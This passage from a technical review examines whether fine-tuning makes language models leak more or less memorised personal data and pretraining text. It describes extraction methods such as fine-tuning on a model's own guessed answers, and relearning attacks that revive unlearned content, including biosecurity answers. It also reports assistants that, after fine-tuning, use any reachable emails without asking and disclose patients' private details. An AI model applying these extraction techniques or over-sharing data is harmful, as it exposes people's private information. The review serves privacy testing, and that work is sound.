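The unexposed model's 13 correct answers are guesses. If the exposed model could guess equally well, 29 of its correct answers before fine-tuning and 50 afterwards came from earlier training. This increase is the clearest evidence in these experiments that fine-tuning can make personal details from earlier training easier to recover. The added weights probably did not contain the missing addresses, because they would then have helped the unexposed model too.

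The LoRA weights may work less well on the unexposed model, because they were trained on the exposed model using answers it had suggested. Running the entire procedure separately on the unexposed model would show how much its guessing could improve. If its score rose from 13 to 25, for example, memory would account for 38 correct answers after fine-tuning instead of 50. The researchers ran the transfer control on only one of the six models, which has 355 million parameters.

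### Addresses that a name does not give away

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues created the names by splitting up the part of each email address before the @ sign, so "alice.smith" became Alice Smith. The question therefore contained most of the answer, and the model mainly had to supply the domain and punctuation. The domain can still reveal something private, such as a person's employer, but completing such an address requires much less memorization than producing an arbitrary one.

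The effect disappeared when the researchers removed this connection. They paired invented names with random 12-character strings and trained GPT-2 Medium until it gave the right string for 95 of 100 names. Training on Wikipedia text then reduced that number to 1, and fine-tuning the model on its own answers left it unchanged. An earlier version of the method, with three rounds of fine-tuning, raised the number only to 2.

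They also used that earlier version on real addresses from outside Enron's domain, and the score barely changed, from 46.0 to 46.7. Fine-tuning on real pairs raised it to 80.7, so a much higher score was possible. The models had evidently learned patterns in Enron's addresses from their own answers, and these patterns helped little with other addresses. The method also added almost nothing after an explicit unlearning procedure.

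Addresses could also be predictable when the names weren't artificial. In another test, the researchers took names and addresses from separate fields in the email headers, and GPT-2 Large improved from 29 to 84. About half of the 50 answers used for fine-tuning were correct target addresses, so the model was partly relearning answers it could already produce. An older run of this test included only people whose correct address was missing from the model's initial suggestions. The recovery rate for these people rose from 0.7% to 66%, but without a matched checkpoint, the test can't separate memory from better guessing.

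Nearly every address in the main *Sleeping Secrets* experiment would fail the overlap test that Luo and colleagues use, because the name contains so much of the address. But the GPT-2 Medium exposed to the addresses got 42 right before fine-tuning, compared with only 13 for the unexposed one, so exposure clearly mattered.

The results for random strings nevertheless support Luo and colleagues on a narrower point, that details are easiest to recover when they can be partly guessed from a person's name. The social security numbers in the Janus study are an exception, although fine-tuning recovered only about 2% of them. That study's use of real examples may explain this exception, since a model's own guesses contain little useful information about arbitrary numbers.

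Hospital identifiers and bank account numbers are more like the random strings than like company email addresses. A test on email addresses alone could therefore exaggerate how easily fine-tuning would expose such numbers.

### Text from a real pretraining corpus

In the Janus study's GPT-2 experiments and in *Sleeping Secrets*, the researchers themselves put the target details into the models. *Amplifying Training Data Exposure through Fine-Tuning with Pseudo-Labeled Memberships* (Oh, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) instead tested text that models had memorised in their original pretraining. It used six sizes of OPT, Meta's family of open base models, ranging from 125 million to 13 billion parameters.

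Each model generated 100,000 texts from an empty prompt. The researchers assumed that texts that read more like human writing were more likely to contain training data, so they used a detector of machine-written text to identify them. They then used reinforcement learning to make each model more likely to produce such text, and generated another 100,000 texts. To count successes, they searched ten of OPT's training datasets for matches of at least 50 tokens.

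OPT-1.3B produced 97 texts with such a match before fine-tuning and 775 afterwards, an eightfold increase. For the other five models, the count rose by a factor of 1.6 to 4.1. Some texts matched the same training passage, but with these repeats removed, the count for OPT-1.3B still rose from 74 to 621.

Since these are base models, the increase cannot come from undoing refusals or a chat format. In the Llama 3.1 experiments on Gutenberg books, by contrast, fine-tuning hardly changed the base model's output. The difference is probably due to the purpose of the training. Oh and colleagues rewarded the model for text that seemed likely to come from its pretraining data, which a hospital would not do when training a model to write discharge summaries.

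The fine-tuned models also used much more computation. Using some of it to generate another 100,000 texts from the original OPT-1.3B might roughly double the 97 matches, which would still leave a large gap. Matches were still rare, appearing in fewer than one in a hundred texts. The researchers ran the comparison once for each model and counted verbatim text of any kind, so most of the matches may not be personal. Wikipedia was the most exposed source relative to its size.

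### Personal data that surfaces later in training

Even ordinary fine-tuning, not aimed at extraction, can make personal data easier to obtain. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text with Enron email addresses inserted, each exactly once. They saved a copy of the model after each tenth of the training and prompted every copy with 25,000 short pieces of unrelated web text. Some addresses did not appear in the output soon after the model had seen them, but did appear in the output of a later copy. The researchers call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorised addresses in their experiments. They saw the same pattern in Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B.

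The content of the later training data largely determined which addresses appeared. For each of four addresses, the researchers went back to an earlier copy of the model and continued training on different data seven times. The address became extractable in only about 36% of these runs. For 177 cases of assisted memorisation, they then removed the later text that shared names with each address and repeated that part of the training. Only ten of the addresses could still be extracted.

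Training on the name "McCarthy" might have produced this result by strengthening a faint memory of a McCarthy's email address, or by helping the model guess a plausible address that happens to be real. Borkar and colleagues confirmed that the original models did not produce the addresses before training, but this does not show how often a trained model would guess a real address it had never seen. They could predict which addresses would surface from the overlap with later text and from how common the email domain was, but both would also help a model guess. Guessing is a less convincing explanation when the prompt is random web text, which contains no clue to a particular person, than when the prompt contains a name.

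The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on ordinary data can expose personal data from pretraining. Their experiment makes this plausible, but the model was trained on the addresses and the later text in the same short run. It would usually have been trained on an address from the web corpus much longer before fine-tuning. The result mainly gives the hospital a reason to test whether the model reveals details about people in the pretraining corpus who share names with patients or staff, since the hospital's notes seem most likely to bring back those details.

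Adding personal data to a fine-tuning set also made models leak more of the personal data already in it. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on increasing shares of the email addresses. The model trained on all of them produced up to 7.5 times as many addresses from the first tenth as the model trained on that tenth alone. This may be because it wrote more email addresses overall, which would give each one more chances to appear. When the researchers removed the extracted addresses and trained again from the same starting point, the new model produced other addresses that had previously been just short of extractable.

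Replacing real records with machine-written ones may not remove the risk either. According to Li and colleagues, *Generated Data with Fake Privacy* (Akkus and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on generated data can increase both the extraction of personal information and the success of membership inference.

### Carelessness with information in the prompt

A fine-tuned model can also reveal private information that it has never memorised. For example, a model used as a hospital assistant might write to a patient's employer to confirm an appointment and mention the patient's HIV diagnosis. The diagnosis would come from the patient's notes in the model's input, not from its training data.

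In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning that looks harmless can make such disclosures much more common. They wrote 3,000 office tasks, each with two equally useful answers. In one answer the assistant used any emails or files it could reach, and in the other it asked for permission first. They fine-tuned five OpenAI models and Llama 3 8B separately on each set of answers, then tested them on 493 unrelated scenarios in which the model had to decide what to share.

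Training on the version without permission reduced accuracy by an average of 70% relative to the original models, which would be equivalent to a fall from 90% correct to 27%. Training on the version in which the assistant asked first reduced accuracy by less than 1.5%, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. The model had learned to use whatever information was available.

Existing datasets had a smaller effect. Training GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on conversations about emotional situations reduced their accuracy by 20% to 24%, while customer-service conversations reduced it by 17% to 19% and school mathematics problems by only 1.7%. Adding irrelevant personal details to the emotional conversations made the drop larger, which is a concern for any organisation whose fine-tuning data contains many such details. The models trained on emotional and customer-service conversations scored about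 the same as before on general knowledge and on refusing harmful tasks, so standard tests would not have revealed the change.

Goel and colleagues distinguish this failure from the recovery of training data, and a tester needs to do the same. If a private detail appears in the output, the tester should first search everything the model received, including retrieved documents and saved memory from earlier conversations. If the detail is there, the model has disclosed the hospital's own information, and tighter access controls could limit such disclosures. If it is not there, the tester can check whether it came from the pretraining corpus or the fine-tuning data, or was a guess.

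## Experiments in which fine-tuning reduced the reproduction of pretraining text

Most of the increases described so far came from aligned models, whose developers had already suppressed memorised text, or from training designed to recover it. A base model has no such suppression to undo, and after fine-tuning for an ordinary task it may reproduce much less of its pretraining text than before. The text can still remain in the weights, and further training can make the model reproduce it again.

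### Code models before and after fine-tuning

Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, tested StarCoder2, a family of open base models for writing code. From its published pretraining corpus, they chose 1,000 samples of Java code, each 300 tokens long and duplicated more than three times in the corpus. In the main test, they gave the model 100 tokens of a sample and counted a success if greedy decoding reproduced the next 50 exactly.

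They then fine-tuned models of three sizes to complete lines of Java, using 20,000 files that were not in the corpus. The table shows the share of the 1,000 pretraining samples that each model reproduced before fine-tuning and after each epoch (one pass over the new files).

| Model | Before | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 38.9% | 8.7% | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 39.5% | 1.5% | 11.0% | 11.6% |
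| StarCoder2-15B | 45.5% | 14.5% | 14.3% | 15.5% |

After fine-tuning, the number of test samples the largest model could reproduce fell from 455 to 155, a loss of about two-thirds. Salerno and colleagues describe this as a loss of about 30% of the extractable samples, but the 30% is a drop in percentage points of the whole test set. With 250 tokens of context, the share of samples it reproduced fell from 54.9% to 23.5%, so a longer prompt recovered some of the missing text, but far from all of it.

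Nearly all of the drop in reproduced samples came in the first epoch. The 7-billion-parameter model then reproduced 95 more samples after the second epoch than after the first, although it had trained only on the new Java files. Salerno and colleagues suggest that the model was still adjusting to unfamiliar data during the first epoch. Whatever the cause, most of the additional samples were probably still in the weights after the first epoch, even though the test did not extract them.

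### Which code disappeared

The researchers sorted 899 of the samples by content. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the extractable share of licence texts fell from 68.55% to 6.45% after fine-tuning. The share of "data carriers", which are dictionaries and other structures that mainly hold data, fell by three-quarters, from 75.61% to 18.90%, but they were the easiest type to extract after fine-tuning. The share of ordinary program logic fell by only about half, from 29.6% to 13.7%.

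The fine-tuning files may explain why the reproduction of licences fell so sharply. They came from projects with copyleft licences, which require modified versions to carry the same terms. StarCoder2's developers had excluded such projects from pretraining. After fine-tuning on thousands of copyleft notices, the model may continue a licence header with their wording instead of the wording from pretraining. Fine-tuning would then have changed which text the model is more likely to produce, and the old licence could still be in the weights.

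Licences also complicate the measurement. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model completed 120 of 917 samples from the fine-tuning files, and 107 of those 120 were licences, presumably because it had learned the same standard wording elsewhere. The three models completed only about 2% of the fine-tuning samples that occurred once when tested before fine-tuning, so chance explains little of the original 39% to 46%. A tester interested in private data should still count licences separately.

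Approximate reproduction fell less than exact reproduction. The largest model's BLEU score, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.71 to 0.54. Part of that overlap comes from patterns common in Java code, since the same model scored about 0.37 on one-off samples it had not yet trained on. But the model probably still reproduced some of the samples that failed the exact test, with small changes.

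The study gives good evidence that fine-tuning can sharply reduce verbatim leakage from a base model. It covers only one family of models, one programming language and text that appeared several times in the corpus. It also used one greedy attempt per prompt, so it can't show how many of the samples the model stopped reproducing would appear in a hundred attempts.

### How traces of training data fade

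The usual explanation for such losses is forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites the effects of older examples on the model's weights. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar et al., 2022) defines forgetting in terms of privacy attacks. A training procedure has forgotten an example to level α after k steps if, k steps after it last used the example, a given attack has a success rate of at most α. For a membership test on equal numbers of members and non-members, α could be 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

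To measure forgetting, researchers trained two copies of a model and added a small set of unusual examples to the data of only one. They then trained both copies on the same kind of ordinary data and repeatedly checked whether an attack could still detect the added examples. In one version, the examples were part of the data for many steps and then removed, which resembles pretraining followed by fine-tuning on other data.

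In a speech-recognition model, canaries repeated 20 times had an exposure of 14.0 bits when the researchers removed them from the training data. After 10,000 more steps, their exposure had fallen to 5.6 bits, which made them about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps it was about 2, close to the value of 1 for an unseen canary. The result for language models is less informative because the 110-million-parameter model tested had memorized little about its canaries. Their exposure reached only about 2 and returned to the baseline within 10,000 steps.

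Repeated examples faded much more slowly. In an image classifier, examples shown ten times were still easier to detect after nearly 20,000 steps than examples shown once were after 200. Examples that were difficult for a fully trained model also lasted longer. Images added just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, faded more slowly than images added after it. Fine-tuning with small steps may therefore erase less than the number of steps suggests.

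On this account, the most recent training examples are the most likely to leak, because the model has had the least training since then. A web page that appeared once near the start of pretraining should be among the least likely to leak, while the model should take much longer to forget a famous novel that appeared hundreds of times.

Jagielski and colleagues attribute forgetting to randomness in the later training data. For the simple case of estimating an average by gradient descent, they proved that an upper limit on how well anyone can tell which example the model saw first shrinks in proportion to 1/k. But forgetting almost disappeared when the attacker knew the exact data and the order of training. By repeating the training of a small image classifier step by step, such an attacker could identify examples from the fifth epoch with 97% accuracy after 95 epochs. No outsider could do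 this for a large language model, but the result shows that whether an example counts as forgotten depends on what the attacker knows. The researchers say that their attacks cannot prove an example has been forgotten.

### Predicting the loss on pretraining text

How much a model forgets also depends on its size and on the amount of fine-tuning data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured both effects in 1,500 fine-tuning runs. They pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then updated all of their weights on 300,000 to 30 million tokens from one of 12 sources, including emails, code and medical papers. In some runs they mixed a little pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. This formula predicted the loss on pretraining text with an average error of about 0.5%:

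loss after = loss before + A × D^β / [(1 + Bp) × N]^α + E

Here D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of pretraining text in the mix. The researchers fitted the other five values separately for each source, and all are positive, so the loss on pretraining text rises more with more fine-tuning data and less with a larger model. E is a small fixed rise of about 0.05, which they attribute to restarting training with larger steps than those at the end of pretraining.

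For abstracts of biomedical papers, the fitted α is 0.78 and β is 0.45. The middle term grows to about 2.8 times its size with ten times as much fine-tuning data, and shrinks to about one-sixth with a model ten times as large. The effect of model size includes the effect of longer pretraining, because the researchers pretrained every model on 100 tokens per parameter. StarCoder2 loosely fits the same pattern, since the largest model kept 34% of its original extraction rate and the smallest kept 27%.

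Mixing in 1% pretraining text prevented most of the forgetting and hardly affected performance on the new task. With the fitted B of 523 for biomedical abstracts, setting p to 0.01 reduces the middle term to about a quarter of its size. For a set of mathematics problems, which differ much more from web text, the same p reduces the term to less than 4% of its size.

These results are changes in loss, which does not directly measure extraction. Bethune and colleagues computed the loss on held-out web text, so it measures how well a model predicts web text in general, including pages it never saw. A rise of 0.1 per token, spread evenly over a 50-token passage, makes random sampling about 150 times less likely to produce the passage. Greedy decoding would still produce it every time if each correct token remained the most probable. The loss on memorised passages may also rise much more or much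 less than the average.

Fine-tuning StarCoder2 models on more Java reduced their verbatim recall of Java samples by around 70%, but probably did little harm to their general ability to predict Java. A stable loss therefore doesn't show that extraction is unchanged.

It is also unclear how the 1% mixture affects leakage. It could preserve memorised passages along with general ability, and the model also trains again on the pages in the mix. When the researchers limited the pretraining text so that the same pages were repeated many times, the model began to overfit them. An organisation that uses this technique should choose pages without personal details and avoid repeating them.

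### Removing text on purpose

Fine-tuning partly reversed the suppression of books in Llama 3.1 405B and the forgetting of personal details in GPT-2. Research on unlearning provides a harder test, because its methods are meant to remove chosen data from a model, not just stop the model from repeating it. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never seen that data.

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the text to be forgotten. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats that text as an answer the model should avoid. It lowers the probability the model gives the text relative to the probability from a frozen copy made before unlearning. This effect weakens as the gap between the two probabilities grows, so NPO is less likely than gradient ascent to ruin the model's other abilities.

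In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li and colleagues applied negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method, to GPT-2 Medium at two strengths. They then repeated their attempt to recover email addresses with the model's own answers, which had worked when the model had only been trained on other text. The attempt moved recovery from 71.0% to 71.3% after moderate unlearning and left it at 32.0% after stronger unlearning.

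This is weak evidence that unlearning removed the addresses. Moderate unlearning had left most of them accessible, and the stronger version still left 32 out of 100. The fine-tuning also used the model's guesses, although real records had worked better. Li and colleagues tested one model and one unlearning method, and they don't claim that unlearning is generally robust.

### Bringing back unlearned text

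Fine-tuning on text related to the unlearned material has been much more effective. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to memorise an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and then to unlearn it. They next fine-tuned the model on general facts about the three main characters, written by GPT-4 and containing none of the excerpt. The model again reproduced parts of the original wording, including after unlearning with NPO.

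They also tested knowledge that a model had acquired before the experiment. Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, scored 5.92 out of 10 on questions about biosecurity and cybersecurity. Its score fell to 1 after unlearning with NPO, then rose to 5.08 after fine-tuning on general background articles, which the researchers had checked did not directly answer the test questions. This result concerns facts and not verbatim text, but it suggests that NPO resisted recovery in *Sleeping Secrets* because of a limit in the recovery method used there.

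A small experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests how fine-tuning can bring back unlearned text. They trained a model on lists of first names containing "Anthony Mark", unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, and then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had originally appeared seven times per list, the fine-tuned model produced "Mark" in every test. With three appearances it did so in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. Unlearning had lowered the probability of each name but left the association between them, so restoring the first name also restored the second. They also found that deeper unlearning was harder to reverse.

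Fine-tuning can bring back unlearned information even when the fine-tuning data concerns a different subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model unlearn ten of the invented authors in a benchmark. They then tried to restore those authors' full names by training the model on either other questions about the same authors or questions that asked for the full names of different authors. The questions about different authors worked consistently better, even though the other set contained the missing names.

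Their analysis suggests that the names returned because the answers repeated the same wording. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrase before each name ("The full name of the author is"), and training on similar sentences restored it. When the researchers paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, the names did not return in the same test. For the hospital, this suggests that fine-tuning on notes and forms with a fixed layout might revive old records with a similar layout, although these experiments did not include medical text.

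Researchers disagree about whether unrelated data is enough to restore unlearned knowledge. Yoon and colleagues found that meaningless filler text restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as relevant text. However, they reported the highest score reached at any point in training, which favours data whose effect fluctuates. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few unlearned or related samples restored the knowledge fully, but unrelated samples did not. That study used methods that scramble a model's internal representation of the unwanted material, so the unlearning method may explain the difference.

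Some recovery tests retrain the model on the very text it was supposed to forget. These tests are less informative, because a model that had truly lost the text could also learn it again. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its own unlearning method performs worse under such a test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a better design, in which the model unlearns a set of facts, is fine-tuned on some of them and is tested only on the rest. It cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which more than 88% of the knowledge came back under tests of this kind.

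It is still unclear whether newer unlearning methods remove text from a model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026) reported the results of further training 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. For two methods that had seemed to remove the target knowledge with little general damage, accuracy on that knowledge recovered by 27 and 30 percentage points. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had damaged the whole model. A failure to recover text is therefore evidence of removal only if the model still works and can still learn.

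Shkabrii and Plant set a stricter standard in *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026). They note that training examples planted for the purpose can remain statistically detectable after unlearning, and propose a method that made one type of planted example undetectable while keeping the model nearly as capable. This is a better result than a model not reproducing the text when prompted, but it doesn't establish what further training could recover.

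### What a fall in extraction means for each kind of access

If the hospital's fine-tuned model reproduces fewer web passages than the original in a test, a clinician who can only prompt it is less likely to see such passages, for the prompts and numbers of attempts tested. The clinician benefits even if the text is still in the weights.

This drop in reproduction doesn't show that the text is safe from someone who can train the model further. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't designed to remove pretraining text, and methods designed to do so have often failed once training resumed. To estimate how much of the text can be recovered, a tester would have to fine-tune the model again on some of the passages it stopped reproducing and check whether it then reproduces others, using passages it was never trained on as a control.

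## What decides whether leakage rises or falls

The state of the model before fine-tuning is probably the best single predictor of whether leakage rises or falls, because a model that already leaks a lot has more room to decrease than one that leaks almost nothing. The largest StarCoder2 model was a base model that already reproduced many of the test samples, and fine-tuning reduced the number of extractable Java samples by about two-thirds. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an aligned model that had reproduced almost no training text, emitted it over 900 times as often after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data, the task and the length of training also matter, and can sometimes reverse the direction.

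### Suppressed text and lost text

A model may fail to recite a passage because training changed how it replies, or because the weights no longer hold the passage in a usable form. A rough formula separates the two. Let s be the probability that the model continues a passage instead of answering, summarising or refusing, and r the probability that it reproduces the training text if it does continue. Then

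probability of reproduction = s × r

The figures below are invented.

| Model | s | r | s × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.95 | 0.40 | 38% |
| Aligned model | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.35% |
| Aligned model fine-tuned to continue text | 0.90 | 0.20 | 18% |

In this example, fine-tuning damages the stored text, since r falls from 0.35 to 0.20. The fine-tuned model still reproduces the passage about 50 times as often as the aligned model, but less than half as often as the base model. In a base model, s is already close to 1, so ordinary fine-tuning can do little except lower the product.

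Liu and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3.1 405B when they tested its base, aligned and fine-tuned versions on the same books. The membership tests on OLMo 2 before and after alignment training also suggest that alignment leaves much of the stored text in place.

Suppression is well supported as an explanation for aligned models. The rival explanation, that fine-tuning on novels just makes a model's prose more like a novel, fits neither the longest matches nor the contrast between old and newly added Gutenberg books. It is less clear why the fine-tuned Llama 405B still leaked less than the base model. Alignment or the later fine-tuning may have overwritten some memorized text, or the model may have only partly returned to continuing passages.

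Alignment can't have suppressed leakage in the GPT-2 experiments, because GPT-2 had no alignment training to undo. Ordinary training on Wikipedia was enough to stop it from outputting the email addresses it had learned.

### Which layers keep the associations

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns it into a new list of numbers called a representation. To find out where the forgotten addresses went, *The Janus Interface* compared representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA). The method runs the same batch of inputs through two models. For each model it builds a table of how similar every input's representation is to every other's, after subtracting the average. In its simplest form, CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

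CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Kᵢⱼ is the similarity between inputs i and j in one model, Lᵢⱼ is their similarity in the other, and the sums run over all pairs of inputs. A value of 1 means both models arrange the inputs in the same pattern, and 0 means the patterns have nothing in common.

The researchers used three versions of GPT-2 Small. The first had just learned the Enron names and addresses, the second had then trained on Wikipedia, and the third was the second after fine-tuning on about 0.1% of the original pairs. They compared the second and third with the first, using pairs that were not in the fine-tuning data. After the Wikipedia training, most layers still resembled those of the first version, particularly the earlier ones, but the last layer did not. Fine-tuning made every layer more similar to its counterpart in the first version and nearly restored the last one.

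The last layer feeds the model's output, so a model could keep an association in its earlier layers and still give the wrong answer. Results from prompting fit this account. Before the Wikipedia training, prompting with examples recovered about as many addresses as fine-tuning did. Prompting quickly became less successful as that training went on, while fine-tuning continued to work.

To test whether the restored layers reflected only the general task of matching names to email addresses, the researchers also fine-tuned on real addresses the model had never seen and on random strings. Neither restored the representations as well as addresses from the earlier training did. The unseen addresses have the same form as the seen ones, so form alone does not explain the difference. For this comparison, the paper gives only the similarity of the representations, not the number of addresses recovered,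 and similar representations do not prove that any particular address is intact.

*Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024) offers some support from larger models. The models were taught new facts and then trained on other data. Mixing random words or generic text into the training made the models retain the facts longer and store them in earlier layers and across more layers than usual.

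### When a training step helps old data

Fine-tuning can help a model predict records that are not in the fine-tuning data, because all of the records share the same weights. The gradient of a loss is the direction in weight space in which that loss rises fastest, and a training step moves the weights the opposite way. If the new examples and the old records have similar gradients, a step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other. Li and colleagues proved that a step on the new examples lowers the loss on the old records if

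⟨g_T, g_S⟩ > (βη / 2) × ‖g_S‖²

- g_T is the gradient of the average loss on the old target records.
- g_S is the gradient of the average loss on the new fine-tuning examples.
- ⟨g_T, g_S⟩ is their inner product, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction.
- ‖g_S‖² is the squared length of g_S.
- η is the step size.
- β limits how quickly the gradient of the target loss can change as the weights move.

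The right-hand side allows for curvature, since a step in a good direction can still overshoot. Take a model with only two weights, where g_T = (1, 0), g_S = (0.6, 0.8), η = 0.1 and β = 2. The inner product is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The squared length of g_S is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the right-hand side is 0.1 and the condition holds. The loss on the old records falls by at least

η⟨g_T, g_S⟩ − (βη² / 2) × ‖g_S‖² = 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05

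If g_S were (−0.6, 0.8) instead, the same step would raise the loss on the old records by 0.05 to 0.07. Chen and colleagues use the same inner product to explain forgetting, which they expect when the product is negative. The same process can therefore cause either recovery or forgetting, depending on the angle between the gradients.

Li and colleagues later measured the angle between the two gradients in GPT-2 Medium. Its cosine was 0.81 for real pairs of names and addresses, 0.63 for model answers selected by an earlier version of their method, and 0.03 for randomly chosen answers. Recovery in the main experiment followed the same order, from highest for real pairs to lowest for random answers. However, the random answers raised the number of correct addresses from 42 to 53, although their gradient was almost at right angles to the target gradient. The angle at the start therefore doesn't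 fully predict the effect of a whole training run. It changes as the weights change, and practical optimisers rescale the gradient, which can reverse the sign of the effect.

Under this condition, the loss on the targets could fall because the model has memorized them or because it has learned the usual form of an address and guesses better. The matched checkpoint is still the stronger evidence for memory.

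### Why a lower loss need not mean extraction

An update can raise the probability a model assigns to the correct token and still stop the model from producing it. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the first is correct. After an update, the probabilities are 0.41, 0.45 and 0.14. The loss on the correct token has fallen, but greedy decoding now chooses the second token. Greedy decoding can produce a whole address from its first token only if the correct token is the most probable one at every position.

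A long passage can remain too unlikely to extract in practice even after fine-tuning makes it much more likely. If the average loss on a 50-token passage falls from 1.0 to 0.9 per token, the chance of sampling it is still only about one in 3 × 10¹⁹ per attempt. When fine-tuning changes an extraction count, the passages responsible are most likely those that were already close to the threshold.

### Likeness to the pretraining data

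Liu and colleagues attribute the strong effect of Virginia Woolf's novels to their similarity to the pretraining corpus. They cite *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) as evidence that such data reactivates knowledge from pretraining. Kotha and Liang studied replay, the practice of mixing generic text like that used in pretraining into the fine-tuning data. They used new text rather than pages the model had already seen.

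In models with 150 million parameters, replay improved performance on the new task. Without it, fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much task data to reach the same loss on instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. In related experiments, replay helped most when the task data was rare in the first stage of training, and it no longer helped with code once 75% of the task data had appeared in that stage. Replay also raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a web-navigation task by up to 4.5%.

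These results support Liu and colleagues only indirectly. Kotha and Liang measured performance on the new task, not memorised text, and they suggest two explanations that don't involve the model recovering memorised text. Replay slightly reduced an instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and it may also keep the model from overfitting a small dataset.

Chen and colleagues found that models can forget more when later training data resembles what they learned earlier. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until the models answered all of them correctly, then on a second dataset. Recall of trivia answers fell to an average of 39.8% when the second dataset contained other unfamiliar facts, and to 57.9% when it contained chat, code or mathematics. Subject matter predicted forgetting poorly, since recall was 87.6% after training on one set of mathematics problems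 and 9.4% after another.

The conflict with the Janus results is smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues started with a model that had perfect recall, which could only fall, and trained it on the second dataset until it had learned that data thoroughly. The Janus researchers started with a model that had almost no recall and fine-tuned it on 30 pairs it had seen before. Learning new facts in a familiar format may also change the connections between questions and answers that the old facts depend on. Similarity between the old and new examples seems to help recovery when the new examples agree with what the model learned earlier, and to harm recall when they require many new answers.

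Recall of the original facts rose from 40.1% to 83.9% when Chen and colleagues mixed 10% of those facts into later training on other kinds of data. Relearning the repeated facts could account for at most 10 points of the 44-point gain. The researchers infer that the weights contained associations the model could not retrieve. But because they added the facts during the later training, the mixture may have prevented forgetting instead of reversing it.

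Adding generic text to the second training stage protected recall less consistently. In a test with pairs of random eight-character strings, it raised recall from 13.5% to 27.8% when that stage taught other facts, but lowered recall from 38.9% to 29.8% when the stage used chat, code or mathematics.

An organisation may still want to use replay to improve performance. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2026) found that a small amount of replay was a better use of computing power than a larger model, but a large amount was not. Training on raw web pages could also teach an aligned model to continue text again, as fine-tuning did with GPT-3.5. None of these studies measured how replay affects extraction.

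### How long to train, and which weights

Fine-tuning on a few examples can produce most of the increase in leakage. In the Janus experiments, GPT-2 Large recovered 15.5% of the Enron addresses after fine-tuning on one pair, 30.6% after ten and 32.1% after thirty, though much of that recovery was probably guessing. In *Sleeping Secrets*, two further rounds of fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 Medium's score from 63 to 60 and GPT-2 Large's from 72 to 68.

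Fine-tuning on more data also overwrites more of what the model learned in pretraining, as the formula of Bethune and colleagues predicts. Fine-tuning may therefore make old text accessible at first and begin to erase it if training continues, although no experiment has tracked both effects in a large pretrained model.

Whether leakage rises or falls can depend on which weights are trained. In an earlier version of their experiment, Li and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. OPT-1.3B gave 35 correct addresses out of 100 after LoRA and 13 after full fine-tuning. In the main experiment, it gave 21 before any fine-tuning. But GPT-2 Medium gave more correct addresses after full fine-tuning (68) than after LoRA (61). LoRA may often preserve more of the original model, but a tester can't assume that it leaks more or less than full fine-tuning.

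### Task format

Fine-tuning affects leakage most clearly when the new task resembles the way testers later prompt the model for its pretraining data. For example, fine-tuning had taught GPT-3.5 to continue text and the GPT-2 models to answer with an email address.

Li and colleagues tested how much of this depends on the content of the examples. When they shuffled the names so that the answers no longer matched the questions, GPT-2 Medium still recovered 63 addresses, as many as with the original pairing. When they replaced the questions with a generic one that named nobody, it recovered 41, one fewer than before fine-tuning. The model evidently needed practice answering questions about named people but didn't need correct information about them, which is further evidence against plain relearning.

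For longer text, leakage also depends on the meaning of the prompt. When the fine-tuned models of Liu and colleagues reproduced an excerpt other than the one in the prompt, that excerpt was 4.4 times as likely as a random one to be among the 10% most similar to the prompt. Tests on a fine-tuned model should therefore include its ordinary task as well as standard extraction prompts.

### Regular and arbitrary details

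Company email addresses have been easier to recover than random strings or identifiers, partly because they are easier to guess. Arbitrary details are also forgotten more easily, since random strings were forgotten the most in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

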